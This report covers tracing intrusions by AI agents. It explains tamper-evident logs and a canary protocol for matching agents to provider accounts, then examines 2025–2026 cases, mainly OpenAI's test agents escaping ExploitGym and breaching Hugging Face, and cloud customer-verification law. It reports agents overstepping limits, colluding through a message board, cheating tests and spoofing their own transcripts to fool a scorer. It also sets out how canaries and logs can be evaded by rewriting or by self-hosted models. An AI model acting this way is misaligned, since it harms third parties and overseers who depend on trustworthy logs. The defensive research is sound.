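A log is better evidence if nobody could have changed it unnoticed. The usual way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. In the *aiAuthZ* (2026) design, each row of the log contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash, and its own hash, which is calculated from the first two and the row's contents. If somebody edits row 500, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 501, so they would have to recalculate the hash of every later row too.

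Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate every row from 500 onwards. To make this detectable, the log's keeper has to deposit the latest hash with an outside party regularly. If an operator keeps both the log and the check on its own systems, others still have to trust it, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. A tree of hashes reduces the data needed to check a large log. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

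Neither method can reveal an unlogged action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email in the chat window. The mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. An auditor can find the violation because three separate systems wrote the records. If the permission server had lost its records for that hour, the auditor could not have determined whether the email violated the policy.

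Zhao therefore wants auditors to compare an agent's log with a record that the agent does not write, kept at a point that every relevant action must pass through. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028, but it does not specify which records would prove a particular claim.

Independent records matter even more when the system is a rogue AI. An AI that controls its own machine can switch off the logging software there or write false entries, but it cannot easily tamper with the logs kept by an email gateway or a model provider.

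### The gap between victim and provider

The victim of an agent's attack can see what the agent did but cannot tell which account is behind it. The model's provider knows the accounts but not what their agents do elsewhere, and a complaint about a break-in does little to help it find the right session among the many that were running. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, for instance, the attack was linked to OpenAI only when the two companies' separate investigations connected.

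Investigators can often bridge this gap with platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but argue that it doesn't work for large numbers of them, because each needs a separate investigation across several organisations. They instead propose planting canaries for the provider to find in its logs.

### The canary protocol

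In their protocol, an authorised body such as the police or a platform's abuse team acts for the victim. It proceeds in four steps:

1. **Inject.** The authority draws up a list of possible canaries, secretly picks some at random and works them into content that the agent will read. If the agent is a scam chatbot, the authority can simply reply to it. If nobody can contact the agent, the authority has to predict where it will go next, for example to the next server on a network it is scanning.
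2. **Request.** The authority notes when the agent read the content, perhaps because a planted file triggered an alert. It sends the chosen canaries and a narrow time window to each participating provider.
3. **Search.** Each provider checks the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the canaries appear in the model's inputs.
4. **Return.** The provider ranks the sessions with enough canaries. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or release the account details through a legal process. The authority never sees the contents of unrelated sessions.

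If the prediction in the first step is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search finds nothing. This error doesn't by itself incriminate anyone else.

The protocol works without help from the agent or its operator, but it requires an honest provider that keeps logs and doesn't warn the customer. It traces the agent to an account, the third level of attribution. A watermark in the agent's messages could at best identify the model, which many customers share.

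### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is an exact piece of text, such as the reference code "RMA-7T4Q19" in a support message. The provider finds it with an ordinary text search. Another session is very unlikely to contain the same long random code by chance.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they had put into conversations and every random identifier in their hacking tests when operators did not try to remove them. Ordinary software can still lose a code by accident, such as when a voice agent transcribes it wrongly or a browsing agent leaves it out of a page summary. An operator trying to avoid detection can have another model reword everything the agent reads, which removes the code but keeps the meaning.

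A semantic canary is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure. A caller might be angry and keep returning to a particular topic, or a web page might look like the site of a small local business. Rewording usually leaves these features in place, and a trained classifier can look for them. Each feature is common on its own, so the authority plants a combination.

The authority plants *k* properties, and the provider reports any session in which it finds at least *m* of them. With *k* = 5 and *m* = 4, the search succeeds even if one property is lost. An operator has to remove at least *k* − *m* + 1 properties to avoid detection, or two in this example.

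The operator may know the full list of properties but not which ones the authority chose. The list for web pages had 28. If an operator could perfectly remove 7 of them from everything the agent read, those 7 would include at least two of the five planted properties, enough to escape, in about 37% of cases. Removing 14 would be enough in about 84% of cases, and the operator would have to remove 25 to be certain of escaping. Chocron and colleagues chose properties that the agent needs for its task, so removing many of them should also make the agent worse at it.

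### How well it worked

Semantic canaries were tested in three settings: conversations, web pages and web-hacking puzzles. The conversations were synthetic, with six messages from the human side, and the canaries were writing patterns in those messages. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An agent built on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted 15 puzzles on pages that contained the canaries.

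The researchers then had a model rewrite the content before the agent's model received it. In simple rephrasing, the rewriting model did not have the list of properties, while in targeted rewriting it had the list and replaced each property it found with a different one. All results below are for *k* = 5.

| Setting | *m* | Recovered, no rewriting | Recovered after rephrasing | Recovered after targeted rewriting | False-positive rate |
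|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Cyber sessions | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked least well on web pages because they repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text. In the conversations, each property appeared in only one message, so the rewriting model had to find and replace only that message.

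Planting more properties in the conversations helped. With *k* = 9 and *m* = 4, the provider recovered 99.4% of them without rewriting and 47% after targeted rewriting. The rewriting also had drawbacks for the operator. In tests with nine properties, it doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of the names and numbers. In the cyber tests, it reduced the share of puzzles solved from 39% to 17% with six properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven.

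These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and Chocron and colleagues did not compare samples of equal length. The classifier may have found more properties because it had more text. If so, long innocent sessions could also produce more false matches than the table suggests.

The cyber results also come from a small sample. The false-positive rate is based on 150 unmarked sessions, so a single false match changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. At *k* = 5, the 96.4% recovered is 27 of only 28 marked sessions. The researchers chose the cyber classifier's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed, which could make the results look better than they would on new data.

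### False matches in a large search

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false matches when a provider searches a lot of sessions. Suppose 100,000 conversations were active in the time window and one of them belonged to the agent. A search with a 96.4% chance of finding that conversation and a 1.5% false-positive rate would also return about 1,500 false matches, so any particular match would have less than a 0.1% chance of being the agent's.

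Stricter settings reduce the number of false matches but miss the agent more often, except in the small cyber test:

| Setting | Rule | Agent's session recovered | False-positive rate | False matches in 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 200 |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 10,600 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 2,000 |
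| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 230 |
| Cyber sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 3,600 |
| Cyber sessions | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 1,800 |

For conversations, requiring six of nine properties removes almost nine in ten false matches, but the provider then misses about one marked conversation in five. It would miss more if the operator rewrote the messages. Targeted rewriting reduced recovery to 47% even when the provider required only four properties.

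The provider can also narrow the time window. If that leaves 1,000 active conversations instead of 100,000, the rule of three in five would give about 15 false matches, few enough for people to review.

A second canary would also help, if the authority can reach the agent again. If the errors in the two searches were independent, only about 22 of the 100,000 innocent conversations would match both times, while the agent's conversation would have about a 93% chance of doing so. The errors would probably be related, though, because a long conversation with many different properties is more likely to match any combination.

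An operator who knows the list and the threshold could have the agent discard everything containing at least *m* properties from the whole list. At the strictest settings in the table, this would prevent any match, but because marked and ordinary content overlap, the agent would also lose 84% of ordinary conversations, 46% of web pages and 43% of cyber sessions. A scam agent can hardly ignore most of its victims' replies, but an agent looking for any vulnerable server might still find one after skipping nearly half of them.

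A match is therefore best treated as a lead. Before suspending anybody, the provider can compare the account's other activity with what the victim saw. Chocron and colleagues also want the provider to review matches before acting, with thresholds that reflect the consequences of accusing the wrong customer.

### When the agent runs its own model

The protocol cannot find an agent that runs on a self-hosted model, because no provider has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents. They argue that the protocol still covers most capable agents, since operators generally prefer providers for their stronger models and convenience. The protocol also covers open-weight models if a company hosts them for its customers.

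An AI system that has copied itself to another machine may still call a provider's model for work that its own model does badly, such as finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. The provider's log would record those calls, and a canary could identify the account if the system sent the provider content containing it. The authority would have to plant the canary in material that the system is likely to need help with.

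The system's own model could make this difficult by reading a suspicious page itself and sending the provider only a short technical question with none of the page's properties. In the tests, the agent relied on the model whose logs were searched for the whole task, so the rewriting had to preserve everything the task required. A system that does most of the work locally can leave out much more.

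If a search succeeded, the provider could suspend the account and examine its other sessions, which might reveal further targets. The account might belong to a customer whose access key the system had stolen. Suspending it would cut off the system's access to the stronger model, but the escaped copies would keep running on their own weights.

The developer may also have logs from before the escape. If the model ran on the developer's servers, these could show its version, its assigned task, the tools and login details it had, and where it sent its weights. Investigators could use them to identify the model and who was responsible for it, and start their search where the weights were sent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that an agent's intent often appears in its reasoning before it takes any outside action, so the logs might also show why the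 model left.

This depends on the developer having kept the logs long enough, somewhere the system could not alter them. Even complete logs end when the copy leaves, so they cannot show how many more copies it made or what those did. If the system started from published open weights, the developer may have no record at all. Any early logs would then be with whoever first ran it, or with the company that rented them the machine.

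## How AI intruders were identified in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, an intruder spent several days inside the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of AI models. Hugging Face worked out from its own records that the intruder was an AI, but could not tell which one. OpenAI identified it, having until then been investigating what it thought was a separate problem.

### What Hugging Face could tell on 16 July

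The intruder got into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets users upload, collected login details there, and spread to several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and noticed the intrusion because several alerts taken together pointed to a break-in. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes a longer account Hugging Face published on 27 July, adds that several security tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority to connect them while it was running.

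On 16 July, three days after cutting off the intruder's access, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole operation. It based this conclusion on the scale and form of the activity. The log held more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived computing environments. The intruder sent its instructions through public websites and kept switching between them. Its software also looked like a framework built for automated security research.

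None of these features is conclusive on its own, since human attackers also use scripts that take thousands of actions. The conclusion was correct, but it was inferred from attack technique, and Hugging Face did not estimate how often such an inference would mistake a well-equipped human team for an AI.

Hugging Face did not get past this first level of attribution. It said it did not know which model was behind the agents, and it considered either a vendor-hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Neither possibility was correct, because the models were running inside their own developer's test environment, and the developer had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test.

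The obvious leads pointed to innocent people. The agents reached Hugging Face through a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open on the internet, so tracing the internet address would have led to that customer. The agents also used the accounts of Hugging Face users whose access tokens were already exposed online. Tang and Saadé warn against presuming that an account's owner is behind its actions, and an investigator who presumed this would have accused those users.

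Hugging Face had better evidence than victims usually do. According to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, staff retrieved some of the agent's own logs from the hijacked program while stopping the attack. They matched these with their own logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Some entries were submissions to a test, and the company concluded that the agent had been trying to cheat on it. But OpenAI had come forward by the time Hugging Face published this, so it is hard to know how much the company could have worked out alone.

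Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

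### How OpenAI found its own agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sealed environment that could connect to Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, and the agents broke out through it. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report, published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
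|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym agents and decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that somebody has gained administrator control of Artifactory. They take it offline. |
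| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after repairs. |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw in Artifactory. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its statement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual account activity at OpenAI, which staff link to ExploitGym. |
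| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they are investigating the same agents. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

OpenAI's staff had noticed agents misbehaving at least three times before the intrusion. In June and July they treated the misbehavior as a problem inside the research network, and the people in charge of incident response did not realize that the agents were exchanging messages.

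The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that the company describes as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's staff at first saw no connection between the alert and that intrusion. They followed a suspicious file to an account at a storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and found that the agents had been keeping stolen material there, including login credentials for Hugging Face.

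OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after finding that its attacker had taken them. This made a connection possible but did not prove it, since two attackers can steal the same credential. Hugging Face then reported two more matches: its investigators had come across the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

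The stolen credentials worked much like the canaries that Chocron and colleagues propose, although nobody had planted them for that purpose. The agents had picked up these distinctive strings from one company, and another company could find them among the agents' files.

Luck also played a part. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no alert on 19 July to start the search. Hugging Face had the server's name among its evidence and might have identified OpenAI from it, but OpenAI's report leaves open whether anyone at Hugging Face had recognised the name before the two companies spoke.

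When OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible, it credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. The team did discover the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, but it took both companies to connect that activity to Hugging Face. Four days before the announcement, OpenAI had been enquiring as a possible victim.

The levels of attribution came in an unusual order. The matching evidence first identified the responsible organisation, and OpenAI then used its own records to find the test runs and the models.

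### Which models and which agents

OpenAI's public description of the models changed over several weeks. On 21 July it named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it said the second model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later clarified that Astra, its next flagship, had not been involved. However, a relative of Astra was among the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It came from the same family but had gone through different final training, so a correct family name would not have been enough to identify it.

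Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI checking part of this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the internal prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, and does not rule out a small contribution from other models.

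The researchers worked mainly from two records. One was a copy of an improvised message board on which roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and private reasoning. To check whether the transcripts covered the right agents, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had created each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the board's relevant traffic. About 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

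Telling the agents apart was harder than identifying their models. The agents made up their own names, and two of the most important agents, which had the same task, both called themselves PHASEONE with different endings. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, and even with complete transcripts, they learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. Someone with only the messages would have had little chance of counting the agents correctly.

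The transcripts were not fully reliable either. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read them, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler substitutions. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because the environments had reset themselves.

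This bears on the assumption that an AI cannot easily alter its provider's logs. The agents corrupted new entries from inside the environment where the provider was recording them, though as far as METR could tell, they did not manage to rewrite old ones. They were trying to fool a scorer and left their reasoning untouched, so the researchers could read it and see what they were doing. An agent that wanted to mislead human investigators would presumably hide its reasoning too.

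The amount of material was another difficulty. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that it had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed.

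METR's findings on the models and the agents' behaviour are independent of OpenAI's conclusions but rest on data that OpenAI supplied. The agreed scope did not cover how OpenAI discovered the agents, so OpenAI is the main source for the events of 17 to 20 July.

### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on when the two companies first spoke. OpenAI's technical report gives the date as 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference, gives 16 July. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, gives a date on or around 20 July, citing Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people. The Reuters date may refer to the first conversation about a shared incident and leave out an earlier enquiry from a customer. OpenAI told Reuters that the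 story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

Wolf and OpenAI both date the break-in to 11 July. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' machines. Identification took nine days from the start of the break-in, or seven from its end, but OpenAI needed only about a day after the alert of 19 July.

Explanations of why the agents did it also differ. Hugging Face and OpenAI both described an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject answers obtained that way. Hugging Face could hardly have discovered this from its own logs, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning and messages.

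Forlini reports that Hugging Face quietly changed its timeline to make clear that the agents had hacked only a customer's program on Modal, not Modal itself. Dubach argues that companies should date such corrections so that readers can see what each company knew at the time.

### Five other cases

In the earliest well-known case, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in its own service in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. A group that the company calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for reconnaissance and break-ins against about 30 targets. Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign in November and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

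In this case, the provider could watch the campaign as it happened because every instruction passed through its servers. It could link the accounts to the targets without waiting for a victim to complain, but identifying the accounts' owners was a further step. Anthropic named a group and a country but no individuals. It was confident that the state was involved, but outsiders cannot check that judgement because they have not seen the account records.

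In the July 2026 incident at AISI, AISI operated the agents, observed what they did and investigated it. The agents' unsanctioned actions included using invented identities. These would have misled the people who encountered them, but not AISI, which had its own records of the runs.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one, had breached three outside organisations during cyber tests that it had set up incorrectly. The earliest test was in April, so at least three months passed before the public learned of it. Once the activity had been connected to Anthropic's tests, identifying the models was easy, as it was for AISI. The delay suggests that records are of limited use until somebody has a reason to search them.

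In two other cases, investigators instead worked from material the attackers left behind. The wiki entry *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets for about seven weeks. Gambit Security disclosed the campaign after recovering the attacker's materials. The operator has not been linked to a state.

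VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* covers a case that OpenAnalysis reconstructed from the logs of AI agents running on a local machine. Codex is OpenAI's programming agent. Such agents often keep session histories, including the user's prompts, the commands they ran and the files they downloaded. This article and the wiki entry are second-hand accounts from outlets with little standing, so their details deserve some caution. Still, they show that investigators can reach the second level without starting from the provider.

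| Case | Who noticed or disclosed it | Time taken | Level reached | Whose records settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, OpenAI found the source | 9 days from the break-in | All four: an AI, two models, ExploitGym runs, OpenAI | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's together |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic noticed it | About 10 days of investigation | Accounts, and a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Anthropic's, as provider |
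| AISI's test runs, July 2026 | AISI's security team noticed it | About an hour from discovery to containment | All four | AISI's, as operator |
| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed it | At least 3 months from the earliest test to disclosure | Models and responsible company | Probably Anthropic's, as operator |
| Mexican government, disclosed February 2026 | Gambit Security disclosed it | Unclear | Two AI platforms and a single operator | The attacker's, which investigators recovered |
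| OpenAnalysis case | OpenAnalysis reconstructed it | Unclear | The AI tools | The attacker's local agent logs |

### What solved the cases

Investigators relied on records in every case, and none of these accounts credits an agent identifier, a watermark or a customer check with solving it. Only GTG-1002 closely fits the pattern of a provider using its logs of a customer's account. AISI and Anthropic were examining tests they had started themselves. Gambit Security and OpenAnalysis used the attackers' own records, and OpenAI and Hugging Face needed to compare evidence from two companies and a storage account at a third.

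Few agents carried identifiers in 2025 and 2026, so the absence of the other measures is weaker evidence against them than it might seem. A fairer test is whether the measures would have helped if they had been in use.

An identifier would probably not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI did not intend its test agents to reach the open internet, so it had no reason to give them a credential for visiting websites. The agents also arrived through a hijacked program and other people's accounts. If Hugging Face had required every agent to present an identifier, they might well have stolen one, which would have pointed to another innocent party.

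Customer checks would not have identified the intruders in the OpenAI and Modal cases. OpenAI was running its own models on its own research systems, so there was no outside customer to check. At Modal, the agents had taken over a customer's program, so even careful verification of the owner would have identified only a victim. The GTG-1002 group did use accounts at a provider. Better checks might have exposed the people behind those accounts sooner, or they might have made the group work harder to get false identity documents.

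A shared channel for comparing evidence would have helped more. By 16 July Hugging Face had traces of its attacker, and OpenAI had known since early July that its agents had taken over Artifactory. If Hugging Face had sent the model developers a list of the servers and storage accounts it had seen, OpenAI could have looked for them straight away. OpenAI would have had to consider itself a possible source, which it apparently did not do when it made its enquiry on 17 July.

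### The cases that never become known

These six cases are a biased sample of what AI agents have done. A case becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises that an AI was involved, finds enough records to explain it and decides to publish. Each step is easier when an organisation behind the agent has logs.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were hijacking user accounts on Hugging Face and looking for weaknesses there as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that used exposed tokens on 13 and 26 May, and on the second date created a repository and a small relay program on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, and disclosed it in August while explaining that intrusion. Without the larger incident and OpenAI's records, the May activity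 might have remained unexplained entries in other people's account histories.

Larger collections have the same bias. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions 44 incidents, documented by METR, in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. This list is useful for studying those agents, but it cannot show how often self-hosted systems do the same.

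A calculation with invented rates shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that half of all AI intrusions come from vendor-hosted models and half from self-hosted ones, and that half of the hosted cases are eventually identified as the work of an AI, but only one in twenty of the self-hosted cases is. Then about 91% of the known cases would involve hosted models, and if six known cases were independent, there would be a 56% chance that all six involved hosted models. The absence of self-hosted systems from six known cases is therefore weak evidence about how common such systems are.

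The cases also make identification seem to work better than it does. Unsolved cases are less likely to appear in a list of AI intrusions, because a victim who cannot establish the first level will report an ordinary break-in. Hugging Face's attackers were conspicuous because they took thousands of actions in a few days, and Forlini notes that most of those actions failed. A slower agent that made fewer mistakes would have given the company less reason to suspect an AI.

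Hugging Face's position on 16 July is probably the best available guide to what would happen with a self-hosted intruder. It had its own records, a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and a capable model to analyse them. It correctly concluded that an AI was responsible but could not name the model or the operator. If the agents had been running on their own weights outside any company's control, no AI company would have been in a position to find the stolen credentials, as OpenAI did four days later.

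Recovered logs could take an investigator further, as the Mexican and OpenAnalysis cases suggest, but only if they come from the right machine. The program that the agents hijacked at Modal was a relay that held commands and their results, while the models ran at OpenAI. Someone looking for a self-hosted system would have to trace the activity through the relays to the machine that holds the weights and runs the model.

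## Cloud customer verification and chip location checks

When a cloud company rents out the machine that runs an AI system, it has an account for the customer, a record of payments and the ability to switch the machine off. Customer verification (KYC) adds a check that the name on the account is real. If no cloud company is involved, investigators can still try to trace the chips through whoever made, sold and shipped them.

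### How banks check their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes what US law requires of a bank. When a trading company opens an account, the bank must verify that the company exists and identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it or own a large part of it. The bank also assesses how risky the customer is and examines riskier customers more closely. It monitors the account while it is open and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury.

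The record of these checks is mixed. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, but regulators did not enforce this rule between 1972 and 1985, and compliance was low. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks reported much more and customers became more evasive. Some customers split larger sums into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, a practice called structuring.

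Front companies remained enough of a problem that FinCEN wrote a rule, due to start in January 2024, requiring companies registered in the US to name the people who control them. FinCEN would have had little need for the rule if banks reliably found the real owners. This suggests that banks' own checks miss many front companies, though the evidence is indirect and gives no detection rate.

The checks also cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, and they rely on international institutions. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries that fail to apply them, while 166 national intelligence units exchange information about money laundering. Egan and Heim note that no established bodies of this kind police access to cloud computing.

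### From bank accounts to computing power

Egan and Heim propose that companies renting out computing power carry out similar checks, but only on customers who use enough of it to train a frontier model. They suggest starting with a threshold equal to the amount used for models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were that large in 2023. Providers could measure a customer's use without looking at the customer's data, because they already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give providers time to finish the checks before the customer crossed it.

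For each customer above the threshold, the provider would record the company's registration, directors and tax number, and each beneficial owner's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to others. It would watch for usage that didn't fit the answers, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile to the government. A company might match because it was on a sanctions list, because nobody could tell where its money came from, or because it wanted far more computing power than the leading models need.

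Egan and Heim also consider AI customers. In a footnote, they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power so that it can replicate. They propose making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

According to Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a provider knows how much computing a customer used far more reliably than it knows who the customer is. Customers can fake much of the information about themselves, including names, billing addresses and IP addresses, but they can hardly alter the record of which hardware they rented and for how long. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest commissioning intelligence reports on the owners, a practice borrowed from finance that is practical here only because there are so few of these customers.

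### The law in late 2026

On 19 January 2021, the White House issued Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The order was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handles export controls, the first request for comments came in September 2021. BIS published a full proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), in January 2024.

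AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the proposed rule. Before opening an account, a provider would have to collect the name, address, telephone number, email address and means of payment of every foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner. A beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The provider would have to verify these details well enough to form "a reasonable belief" that it knew the customer's true identity. It would also have to log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account, and keep all these records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would need a similar programme.

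These identity checks had no minimum amount of computing power, so even a free trial would count. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that under a later order, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyber attacks. Customers were exempt from both requirements once the provider had established that they were American.

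The civil liberties group CDT (2024) warned that storing sensitive identity data would make providers attractive targets for thieves. It also objected that the government would receive customer records without the subpoena, court order or warrant that existing law requires. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of the original order but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

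The proposal appears to have stalled. A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed it as not enacted, and Executive Order 14110 is no longer in force.

By 2026 the concern in Washington had shifted from hackers to Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in other countries. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, so its chip controls did not cover renting. On 12 January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to rented chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that the bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November.

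In a Federal Register (2026) rule of 15 January, BIS used its existing powers to make certain chip sales to China conditional on the buyer screening its own remote users. In March, Commerce withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

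A narrower rule on remote access took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo more than a set amount of computing power. K&L Gates' *BIS Targets Remote Access To Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule covers access through an intermediary, and that a data centre may need authorisation for chips it already has if it starts to rent them to such companies.

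Under the rule's own version of KYC, suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and reads the rule as presuming that, after a refusal, the supplier knows of a violation. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority for the rule, since BIS had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act.

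| Measure | Who would check whom | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers check foreign customers | Not enacted as of March 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS power to regulate remote access | Passed by the House, not by the Senate as of mid-November 2026 |
| January 2026 rule on chip sales to China | Buyers of certain chips screen their remote users | Published 15 January 2026 |
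| November 2026 rule on remote access | Chip suppliers ask foreign data centres about customers from listed countries | In effect since 19 November 2026, open for comments until January 2027 |

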